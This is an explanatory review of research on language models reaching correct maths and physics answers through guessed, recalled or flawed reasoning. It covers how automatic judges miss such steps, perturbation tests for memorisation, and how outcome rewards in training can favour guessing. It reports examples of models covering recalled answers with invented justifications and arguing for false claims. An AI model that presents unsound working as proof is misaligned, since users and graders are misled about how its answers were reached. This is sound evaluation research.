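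Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed working. The results varied widely. GPT-5 had flawed working behind 4 of its 29 right answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro behind 8 of 27 (30%), Claude 4 Sonnet behind 11 of 26 (42%) and o4-mini behind 12 of 25 (48%). These rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical benchmark, because the researchers chose problems that invite such answers.

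In Boye and Moëll's early study, about 10% of right answers came with wrong solutions, but the rate differed widely between models. Mixtral 8x7B, the weakest model, gave four right answers, all with wrong solutions, while o3-mini gave 42, of which two had wrong solutions.

The most recent estimate comes from *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Claude Opus 5, the only judge, found that an average of 7.2% of correct answers had derivations that did not justify them. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

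In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive a quantity called the central charge in terms of a parameter λ. One line of its working simplifies to a central charge of 2, whatever λ is. The model then cited "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct answer, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which it had probably recalled.

The 7.2% leaves out cases where a model simply stated a remembered answer, because Liu and colleagues excluded responses with too little derivation to assess. Their problems were also easier for the models than HLE is, and twelve models scored above 95%. Still, their result is close to the 5% that Ren and colleagues' figures give for the three panel members in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a faulty supporting argument behind only 2 of 154 correct answers to HLE physics questions. The 21% for mathematics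 should therefore not be applied to other sciences.

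## Whether automatic checkers notice the invalid step

A checker that knows the right answer can reject a solution with a wrong answer just by comparing the two. If the solution's answer is right, the checker has to follow the derivation to find an invalid step. Language models that grade solutions often seem to rely on the final answer, even when they are told to check each step. They can often do this without an answer key by solving the problem themselves.

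*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a test in which models checked solutions that had correct answers but trivial flaws added to their reasoning. Frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, rated these solutions flawless 17% to 48% of the time. The paper suggests that a correct answer biases the checker towards approval. In support, it reports that changing a checker's internal representation of the final answer often reversed its verdict.

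### Errors inserted into correct solutions

Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k is meant to exclude lucky guesses by counting an attempt only if its answer is right and a judge also approves its working. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.)

Suppose a model makes four attempts and two reach the right answer. If we pick two of the four at random, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 5/6. If the judge approves only one of the two right attempts, the chance that our two picks include it is 1/2.

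This correction works only if the judge detects invalid steps. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges on 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models. The problems came from competitions and school exams in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered copies of each solution. Each judge marked every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

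| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the working | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted, right answer kept | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed, working untouched | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

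Changing a number in the working made no measurable difference to any judge. Some of these changes may have been harmless, because later steps could still use the original number, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check this by hand. Deleting the last quarter of the working may also do little damage if the model was only double-checking an answer it had already reached. But the judges' instructions told them to look for calculation errors and missing steps even when the answer was correct, so a careful judge should have rejected more of the altered copies.

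The copies with wrong answers are stronger evidence. Replacing the answer throughout the working damages more of the mathematics than replacing it only at the end, so a judge that checked the steps should be at least as likely to reject the copy. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were more likely to accept it, so both seem to check mainly whether the working agrees with the answer. R1-distill, the judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, accepted most of the wrong answers with either kind of replacement.

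Wrong answers close to the right value were especially hard to catch when the working supported them. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of wrong answers that were consistent with their working and within 1% of the right value, but only 26% of those that were more than twice the right value.

This weakness makes CoT-Pass@k hard to interpret. With 64 attempts per problem, using Qwen3.6 to check the working lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The newer models may well reason more soundly, but the judge would also approve most of their correct answers if the working contained errors like the inserted ones. A problem also still counts as solved if the judge approves just one attempt with a correct answer.

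Some of the remaining difference comes from unfinished judgements, which can't count as approvals, rather than from rejections. When Gemma 4 judged Qwen3.5 solutions to the competition problems, it reached its length limit on 33% to 54% of its judgements, depending on the benchmark. In the runs where Qwen3.5 wrote long reasoning traces, Gemma 4's judgements lowered the score by 5.7 points, and counting the unfinished ones as approvals removed 93% of that drop.

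### Errors that models made themselves

The edits a program makes to a solution may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Yeadon and colleagues therefore used 237 unaltered solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They combined physicists' annotations with a debate between two language models to decide whether each answer was right and where the first false statement was.

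Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false statement. In eight of these, the model later corrected the mistake or made it while exploring an approach. Seven contained a false remark that the answer didn't depend on, and seven had a numerical or algebraic error that didn't change the result. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

One of these two was about a violin fitted with a mute. The question asked which group of quantities changes and whether the last quantity in the group, a resonance frequency, moves up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude was a different quantity in the group. The answer was correct, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

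In the other case, the task was to count the eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) below 14. The model wrongly claimed that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice. The two eigenvalues it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

The total of two depends on treating the seven calculation errors as harmless. In one, the model included the same wrong factor, always 1 or −1, in two expressions, and the factor cancelled when the expressions were multiplied. A strict marker might not accept this, as with the solver who found x = −5 and correctly reported |x|. Counting all seven would raise the total to nine out of 154, or about 6%.

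Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight models to find the errors, with and without the right answer. When they supplied the answer, they also warned the models that a solution can reach it after a false step. On solutions with wrong answers, supplying the right answer raised the average detection rate by 30 percentage points, and every model then flagged at least 85% of these solutions.

The average detection rate on the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 3, so the decline could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

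Even the 52% overstates how well the checkers did, because some flagged clean solutions almost as often as flawed ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, flagged 94.5% of all solutions. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags and the share of clean ones that it passes. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure. Among solutions with right answers, the checkers averaged 58.6% without the answer and 59.7% with it.

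A checker can have a high balanced accuracy on a mixed set of solutions and still miss invalid steps that lead to correct answers. A program that compared only final answers would score 88.8% on all 237 solutions. It would flag the 83 with wrong answers and pass all 130 clean ones, but it would miss all 24 that have correct answers and invalid working. The eight models averaged only 79.6% when they had the answer.

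### Why the physics rate is so much lower

Two out of 154 is about 1.3%. By Ren and colleagues' figures, a similar group of leading models reached about 21% of their right answers in mathematics, and about 5% in physics, through solution hacking.

Much of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements as errors, but not omitted proofs or plausible claims without support. The solver who sees squares in 1, 4, 9 and 16 and then squares 1,000 writes nothing false, so they would record no error in that solution. It would be a hack under Ren and colleagues' definition, because the solver guesses the rule that the problem is meant to test. Formula guessing, Ren and colleagues' largest category in mathematics, also produces no false statement when the guessed formula is right.

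The physics questions also gave models fewer chances to guess. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions, questions that mainly tested factual recall, and questions with more than one defensible answer. They also told the models to write numbered steps, each with one logical operation, so the models may have written out arguments they would otherwise have skipped.

For physics alone, little may be left to explain, since two cases out of 154 are consistent with an underlying rate of up to about 5%. The annotators also had the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

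The physics study therefore shows that leading models rarely reached right answers on these questions through a clearly false step, but not how often they left a necessary step unproved, which is the more common problem in mathematical shortcuts.

Missing steps may also be harder for a checker to notice than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models looked for errors that researchers had inserted into reasoning about images. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omitted premises. Reasoning about images differs from mathematics, but a missing step poses a similar difficulty in both, because nothing written is wrong and the checker has to work out what should be there.

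### Graders with a reference solution or marking scheme

A marking scheme can help an automatic grader because it lists what a complete solution must contain. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem. It awards two points for proving a key lemma and none for a solution that gives "specific examples only". A grader that follows it can't give points to a solution that only extrapolates from small cases, even if the pattern is convincing.

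Ma and colleagues tested automatic graders on 435 solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts had already marked each solution from 0 to 7. The table shows how OpenAI's o3 performed as a grader when given different information.

| What o3 received with the problem and solution | Average error in marks | Within one mark of the experts | Average mark above or below the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
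| Nothing else | 1.68 | 50% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 73% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 77% | −0.01 |

Without either aid, o3 overrated weak proofs the most. On proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 2, its marks were on average 1.7 too high.

Some of the improvement may come from giving o3 the same marking scheme as the experts, since its marks agreed less with theirs when it used a newly generated one. Even the best version sometimes rewarded solutions that followed the scheme's structure but whose central claims were false, or treated a fatal error as a small gap in justification.

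A valid proof by an unexpected method may also fail to match the marking scheme. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by collecting several solutions to each problem, grouping them by method and building a marking scheme from the group closest to the submitted proof. Its marks agreed better with human marks than those from a single request to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a single request, Gemini could usually tell correct proofs from incorrect ones but marked weak and partly correct work too generously.

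Language models can grade proofs too leniently even with a good marking scheme. The judges in *QEDBENCH* used marking schemes that experts had refined, yet Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the university-level proofs, while the human experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored proofs too high, by up to 0.18 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

These comparisons include many proofs that made little progress, so they don't show how often a marking scheme reveals that a solution with the right answer lacks one necessary step.

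### Asking about a particular step

A checker can also examine one inference at a time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often make invalid inferences in their proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them on their own. Asking a model about a doubtful step separately might catch a mistake it missed in the full proof.

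That result comes from formal logic, where an inference is easy to isolate. Yeadon and colleagues tried something similar in physics by showing checkers each solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.4%. The checkers had to judge every step, so a long solution gave them more chances to raise a false alarm.

If a solution leaves a claim unproved, a marker can ask the model that wrote it to prove the claim, so that someone can check the argument. If the model can't supply a proof, the original answer remains unjustified. A fluent reply isn't enough to justify it, because the argument may still be wrong. In the Turbo the snail problem, Deep Think wrote completely wrong arguments for the right answer.

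A sound reply justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model first found it. To test whether the model memorized the answer, researchers can alter the problem so that the memorized answer is no longer right.

### What a proof in Lean guarantees

Lean rejects an invalid step even if its conclusion is true, but a model can still mistranslate the problem into Lean. For example, a model asked to formalise the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers might write the sum of 2k + 1 for k from 1 to 1,000. That sum starts at 3 instead of 1, and Lean would accept a proof that the total is 1,002,000.

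*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li et al., 2026) applies Lean to problems that are checked by their final answers. One language model solves the problem, and another translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement. A judge compares the statement with the original problem. If the judge accepts the statement, another model writes a proof for Lean to check.

The system rejects proofs that introduce new axioms or leave placeholders for missing steps, so the proof itself can't assume an unproved conjecture. The statement being proved could still include the conjecture as an extra assumption, which is one of the things the judge checks for.

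Leang and colleagues measured how much the system depends on this judge, using the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American high-school competition. With the judge, the system certified answers to 19 problems, all of them correct. Without it, the system accepted the first statement that Lean could process and certified 11 answers, five of them wrong. In all five cases, Lean had accepted a valid proof of a statement that did not match the problem.

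The judge is a language model and can make mistakes too. But a formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a person who knows Lean can check the statement with far less work than it would take to grade the whole solution.

A failed attempt at a Lean proof is harder to interpret. The answer may be wrong, the translation into Lean may be faulty, or the model may not have found a proof. The share of answers without a Lean proof is therefore a poor estimate of how many were guesses.

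A successful Lean proof doesn't validate the model's original working. A model could guess from four sums that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and another model could then prove the formula by induction in Lean. The second model's proof would justify the answer, but the first model would still have only guessed it. Leang and colleagues' system produced formal proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the written explanations did not always match them. They added another language model to compare the two and send back incomplete explanations.

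## Testing for recall by altering the problem

A model may have seen a published problem, or one very like it, during training. Its answer could then come from memory, and readers often can't tell this from the written working. To test for recall, researchers change the problem slightly and compare the model's accuracy before and after.

### Three kinds of recall

"Recall" can mean remembering the answer to this exact problem, recognising the problem as a known theorem stated in another form, or applying a similar theorem whose conditions don't hold. Only recognising a known theorem can give a valid derivation, and the solver still has to show that the theorem applies.

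The remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 101 is 1. A model that only recalls this answer has not justified it. Another model might use Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Its derivation is complete once it has checked that 101 is prime and that 2 is not a multiple of 101, even though it recalled the theorem from memory.

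The altered problem is to find the remainder when 2⁹⁰ is divided by 91. Fermat's little theorem doesn't apply because 91 = 7 × 13, although 91 looks prime and the problem looks the same as before. A model that uses the theorem anyway will answer 1. Since 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. And 2⁹⁰ = (2¹²)⁷ × 2⁶, so the correct answer is 2⁶ = 64.

The same mistake can also produce a right answer. Dividing 3⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 1, because 3⁶ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1 and 90 is a multiple of 6. A model that mistook 91 for a prime would get full credit, and the mistake would show only on the version with 2⁹⁰.

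### What each change can detect

Researchers alter problems in three main ways, illustrated here with the problem "Let N = 2¹⁰⁰. Find the remainder when dividing N by 101."

| Change | Altered problem | Correct answer | Does the old answer, 1, still work? | Does Fermat's theorem still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | Call the number xcQ7 instead of N | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Change a constant | Divide 2¹⁰² by 101 | 4 | No | Yes |
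| Change a condition | Divide 2⁹⁰ by 91 | 64 | No | No |

Renaming is a weak test of memory because a model that has memorised the original problem can still repeat the old answer. Changing a condition is the most demanding test, but it often makes the problem harder too, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the model relied on recall.

### MATH-Perturb

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) altered 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two versions of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible while making sure the answer changed. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one. The models were not allowed to run code, because they could have solved many of the problems by brute-force search.

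The study tested 18 models, all now well out of date. These are six of them:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

(The paper's headline drop of 16.5 points for o1-mini compares the hard version with the simple one. Compared with the original problems, the drop is 15.8 points.)

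The results for MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, are the clearest sign of memorised problems. MATH has a public training set and a separate test set, and the 279 problems came from both. MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 of their simple versions. It solved 6 of the 115 test problems and 9 of their simple versions. If the simple changes had made the problems harder, its score on the test problems should have fallen too. o1-mini scored about the same on both versions, going from 154 to 153 on the training problems and from 109 to 112 on the test problems.

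The drops in score on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret, because even a model with no memory of the original problems would probably do worse on these versions. The annotators raised the degree of polynomials, made numbers too large for brute force and removed helpful symmetries. Huang and colleagues say these versions need harder problem-solving skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes the added complexity.

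To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read the wrong solutions that models gave to hard versions of problems after solving an easier version. From 20 such errors, they estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 19% to 64%. The other errors were ordinary failures, such as calculation errors, missed cases and unjustified claims.

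One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 runs of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This puts the second presenter in the middle of the three, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

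Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution required all three to sit together and gave the answer 1/12. The model failed in 10 of 20 repeated runs, and Huang and colleagues attribute three of those failures to memorisation. But a solver who had never seen the original problem could easily misread the condition the same way.

Models rarely repeated the original solution word for word. For most, fewer than 10% of wrong answers on hard versions matched the original answer, although the share was higher for three of the strongest models. Usually, they went wrong by using a method or assumption from the original problem that no longer fitted.

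Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Models then solved many hard versions that they had previously failed, but failed many that they had previously solved, so most models gained less than five percentage points overall. A familiar solution can therefore mislead a model, at least when it is in the prompt.

### Altered Putnam problems

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) wrote five variants of each of 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Four variants only rename the variables, and the fifth changes the constants but keeps the steps of the solution. About three-quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and a language model graded the submitted proofs against reference proofs.

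These are the results for three of the 18 models:

| Version | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% |
| Clear names, such as populationDensity | 52.8% | 75.2% | 23.0% |
| Unrelated words, such as walnutVioletTerrace | 47.6% | 74.3% | 22.2% |
| Misleading terms, such as primeFieldOrder for a real number | 49.5% | 72.8% | 21.7% |
| Random characters | 46.8% | 72.9% | 21.4% |
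| New constants | 38.6% | 63.5% | 13.8% |

(The paper's discussion section gives different figures for o3, a fall from 48.8% to 38.5% with new constants.)

Clear names change the original wording, as random characters do, but o3's score did not drop with clear names. Its losses with the other names are therefore more likely to come from confusing notation than from failing to recognise a memorised text. Gemini and Claude lost about three points even with clear names, so familiar wording may have helped them a little.

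New constants caused much larger falls, of 13 to 15 points, for these three models. Faulty variants could explain some of this, since o3 both wrote and checked the variants. Hao and colleagues calculate that the chance of a flawed variant passing is below one in ten billion, but they assume that several copies of the same model make mistakes independently. Their human spot-check of a tenth of the variants is better evidence. It found no substantive errors, which is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 3%, too low to account for the fall.

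The new constants may also make some problems harder, even when the steps are the same. For example, terms that cancel in the original may not cancel in the variant. The study has no comparison group of unseen problems, so it can't show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the model no longer being able to recall the answer.

The types of error don't show whether the models relied on recall either. Hao and colleagues sorted errors into confused symbols, omitted steps, arithmetic mistakes and "logic hallucinations", and the last group made up about three-fifths of the errors in every version. New constants therefore didn't produce a distinctive kind of mistake, but none of the four categories would identify a model that had repeated the old problem's answer.

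### Results from 2026

Leading models now handle changes in presentation better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of problems in 13 ways, and accuracy fell on average by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. On competition problems from AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% when the text wound back and forth in rows and 65% when it did so in columns. The benchmark mostly tests whether models can read scrambled text, because the answers never changed and a model that decoded a problem could still have given a memorized answer.

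*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models on well-known probability puzzles and on disguised versions of them. Average accuracy was more than 20% lower on the disguised versions, although the set was small and some of the stronger models still identified the original puzzle.

One disguised puzzle reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a car is behind one of three doors and the player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens one of the other doors, which has no car behind it. The player should switch to the remaining door, because the first choice is right only a third of the time.

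In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which is the one the player wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens a door at random from those the player didn't pick that hide a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three equally likely first choices:

- If the player picked the golden sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one.
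- If the player picked the car, the host had a 1/2 chance of showing the ordinary one.
- If the player picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it.

The first case is now twice as likely as the second, so staying wins with probability 2/3. Several models answered "switch", but the classic argument for switching requires a host who never reveals the prize the player wants, and this host could have revealed it.

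Another approach is to reverse the problem. A question asking for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers, for example, becomes "The first n odd numbers add up to 1,000,000; find n." *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed problems from six benchmarks and tested 20 open models. Some scores fell, such as DeepSeek-R1-32B's on AIME 2024 (from 56.8% to 37.5%), but others rose, such as Gemma3-27B's on AIME 2025 (from 16.4% to 43.6%), so an altered problem can evidently be easier than the original. Even when a model's score barely changed, it did not always solve the same problems in both forms.

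Across the six benchmarks, models gave the original problem's answer to between 0.2% and 2.9% of the reversed problems. In one case, the model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, stated that a length can't be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. The original answer was 20, and nothing in the calculation leads to it. Zhao and colleagues found such repetition more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in the training data, but they call the evidence for memorisation suggestive, not conclusive.

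A fall in accuracy can also depend on the method the model uses to solve the problem. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), two methods that have the model write a program failed on 9 of 11 instances of one altered word problem, while reasoning in words failed on 2. Memory of the original problem is unlikely to explain that difference.

Some tests alter a true statement to make it false, then ask the model to prove it. *BrokenMath* (2025) did this with competition problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) did it with 87 claims from recent research papers. A model passed if it identified the claim as false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the claims, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. The research papers dated from February to April 2026 and the models couldn't search the web, so the models probably weren't remembering the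 true versions. These failures show that the models are ready to argue for whatever the prompt asserts, which would also make them less likely to notice when a theorem's conditions don't hold.

The newest models can still overlook a changed condition. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs contradictory problems with consistent ones. On one contradictory problem, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 all gave answers that match the result of ignoring one of the given measurements.

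### Shortcuts that survive the change

An unchanged score on altered problems is evidence against a memorised answer, but it doesn't show that the model has a valid derivation. The solver who guessed the rule for sums of odd numbers will still be right when the problem changes from 1,000 numbers to 2,000. Setting all the variables equal also works on any altered inequality whose best case is still symmetric.

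### When knowledge replaces creativity

FrontierMath uses problems written specially for the benchmark, so a model is unlikely to recall their answers. It may still recognise a known result, as Deep Think did when it recalled Defant's formula for the stack-sorting problem. Epoch AI argues that knowledge can partly replace creativity in this way, because a solver who knows more of the existing work has less to invent. The technique a problem needs is often in the literature, even if the problem's author doesn't know it.

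Epoch AI compared Deep Think's results with ratings from 1 to 5 that authors had given their own problems. A negative correlation means the model did worse on problems with higher ratings.

| What the author rated | Correlation with Deep Think's success |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge needed | −0.22 |
| Precision needed | −0.24 |
| Creativity needed | −0.09 |

The correlation for creativity is weak and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). This fits the argument that models can avoid the need for creativity, but authors may also differ more in what they call creative, which would weaken the correlation. None of the three ratings predicts success well, and even precision accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

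Epoch AI concludes that better knowledge and more precise calculation best explain Deep Think's progress. The correlations give limited support for this, because they show which problems were hard for the model, not what had improved since earlier models. Most other models Epoch AI tested showed a similar pattern.

Jonathan Novak's Tier 4 problem is a clearer example of useful recognition, because recognising the type of problem was part of the intended solution. Novak explained that it belongs to a fairly large class of limits from random matrix theory, all of which can be evaluated with essentially the same argument. Deep Think solved it by the approach he had in mind, and no model from another developer had solved it before.

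Dan Romik, another mathematician who tested Deep Think for Epoch AI, gave it two challenge problems of his own. On the first, it recognised which known techniques were relevant and reached the correct answer by applying them heuristically, but it did not fully justify the answer. Romik thought the second needed more original thinking. Deep Think failed to solve it, although the older o3-mini had succeeded.

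## What happens when prompts or training discourage shortcuts

Training with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, could teach a model to take shortcuts, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Researchers have tried to discourage shortcuts either by telling trained models not to guess or by rewarding the derivation during training.

### Why guessing pays

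Suppose a model is stuck on a problem but has narrowed the answer down to 20 equally likely candidates. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.05 on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better choice however small its chance of success.

Deducting 0.1 for a wrong answer would reverse this. The guess would then score 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045 on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 1 in 11.

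A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an abstention earns 0, a group of seven abstentions and one correct guess averages 1/8. Training then makes the guess more likely because its reward is above average, and makes the honest abstentions less likely because theirs are below it.

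Ren and colleagues conjecture that this incentive explains the shortcuts they found, but they have not tested this with a training experiment. Shortcuts became steadily rarer across versions in two of the three model families they compared, although the developers may also have used other rewards.

### Why valid reasoning may still win

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that an outcome reward favours sound reasoning because it reaches the right answer more often. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let α and β be the chances that sound and unsound attempts, respectively, reach the right answer. The average reward for a sound attempt is then (1 − p)(α − β) higher than the group's average, and the average reward for an unsound attempt is p(α − β) lower. If α is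 greater than β, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 attempts are sound, and 18 of those reach the right answer, as do 24 of the 80 unsound attempts. Most of the right answers then come from unsound attempts, but training still favours the sound ones because their average reward is 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the unsound ones.

This argument's weakness is that it treats all unsound attempts as one group. Suppose 20 of the 80 unsound attempts set all the variables equal and get the right answer 18 times, while the other 60 get it six times. The average for unsound attempts is still 0.3, but the average for this shortcut is 0.9, the same as for a valid derivation. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce a bad habit that happens to give right answers.

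Their main evidence compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained on outcome rewards. On pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the original model caught up with the trained one and overtook it as the number of attempts per problem rose. On CoT-Pass@k, which also requires a judge to approve the working, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on another that contains many physics problems.

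This evidence depends heavily on the small model R1-distill as the judge. In the later audit by Taşaltı and colleagues, R1-distill approved solutions with a changed number in the working as often as unaltered ones. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its judgments by hand, but repeated runs don't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

The judge does respond to the working, however. Taşaltı and colleagues found that four different judges, including R1-distill, lowered the scores of older Qwen2.5 models by similar amounts. All the rejected answers were correct, so something in the working must have led to the rejections. But if the judges were reacting to untidy working, they would also approve more solutions from a model that had only learned to write more neatly. The comparison therefore supports the claim that training improved the reasoning,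 but it is a poor measure of how much.

Even by this judge's assessment, the model's reasoning improved slowly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of correct answers with reasoning the judge approved rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the soundness of the reasoning.

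*FAPO* (2025) reports less favourable results. Using Qwen3-32B as a judge, it found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of various models' correct answers. In a simulation of training, that share stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. The simulation used each problem's success rate as a stand-in for training progress, so it is weaker evidence about change over time than an actual training run.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require judging the reasoning. The researchers took reasoning traces that had ended in the right answer, kept the first 90% of each and had the model write new endings. If the kept part had nearly settled the answer, most new endings should also have been right. For short traces, the new endings were much less reliable, which suggests that many of those answers were late guesses. The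 test can't detect an early guess, though, because a model that fits a wrong or unproved formula halfway through will probably reach the same answer each time it completes the trace.

### Telling models not to guess

Ren and colleagues tested four prompts designed to discourage shortcuts. Each allowed the model to write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of an answer, because a model that had to answer might hide its guess.

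- The ban-list prompt forbids specific shortcuts, such as extrapolating from small cases without proof.
- The necessity prompt gives no credit unless the reasoning proves that the answer is the only possible one.
- The guardrail prompt is similar but allows a search if that is the intended method and the model shows that it is complete.
- The pre-commit prompt makes the model name its method before it starts, then label each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step is a guess, the model must abstain.

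GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, giving 1,008 solutions per prompt. The panel of judges described earlier checked the solutions for shortcuts, and the adjusted score again leaves out the correct answers that the panel flagged.

| Prompt | Abstained | Flagged, of all attempts | Right answers | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
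| Standard | 0% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 34.7% |
| Ban-list | 13.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| Necessity | 16.5% | 9.6% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Guardrail | 13.1% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 35.1% |
| Pre-commit | 22.5% | 6.9% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Ren and colleagues infer that the lost score did not reflect real ability. They argue that if the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, banning shortcuts should have raised the adjusted score. The models mostly abstained instead.

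The first three prompts fit this explanation well, since they reduced the number of right answers but barely changed the adjusted score. The pre-commit prompt fits it less well. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those points, about two-fifths, came from answers that the study's panel would have accepted as sound.

In physics, the loss was almost entirely of this kind because few right answers there had relied on shortcuts. The pre-commit prompt lowered accuracy from 28.1% to 21.2% and the adjusted score from 26.7% to 20.9%. The other three prompts also lowered the adjusted score. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have solved some of the problems they abstained on.

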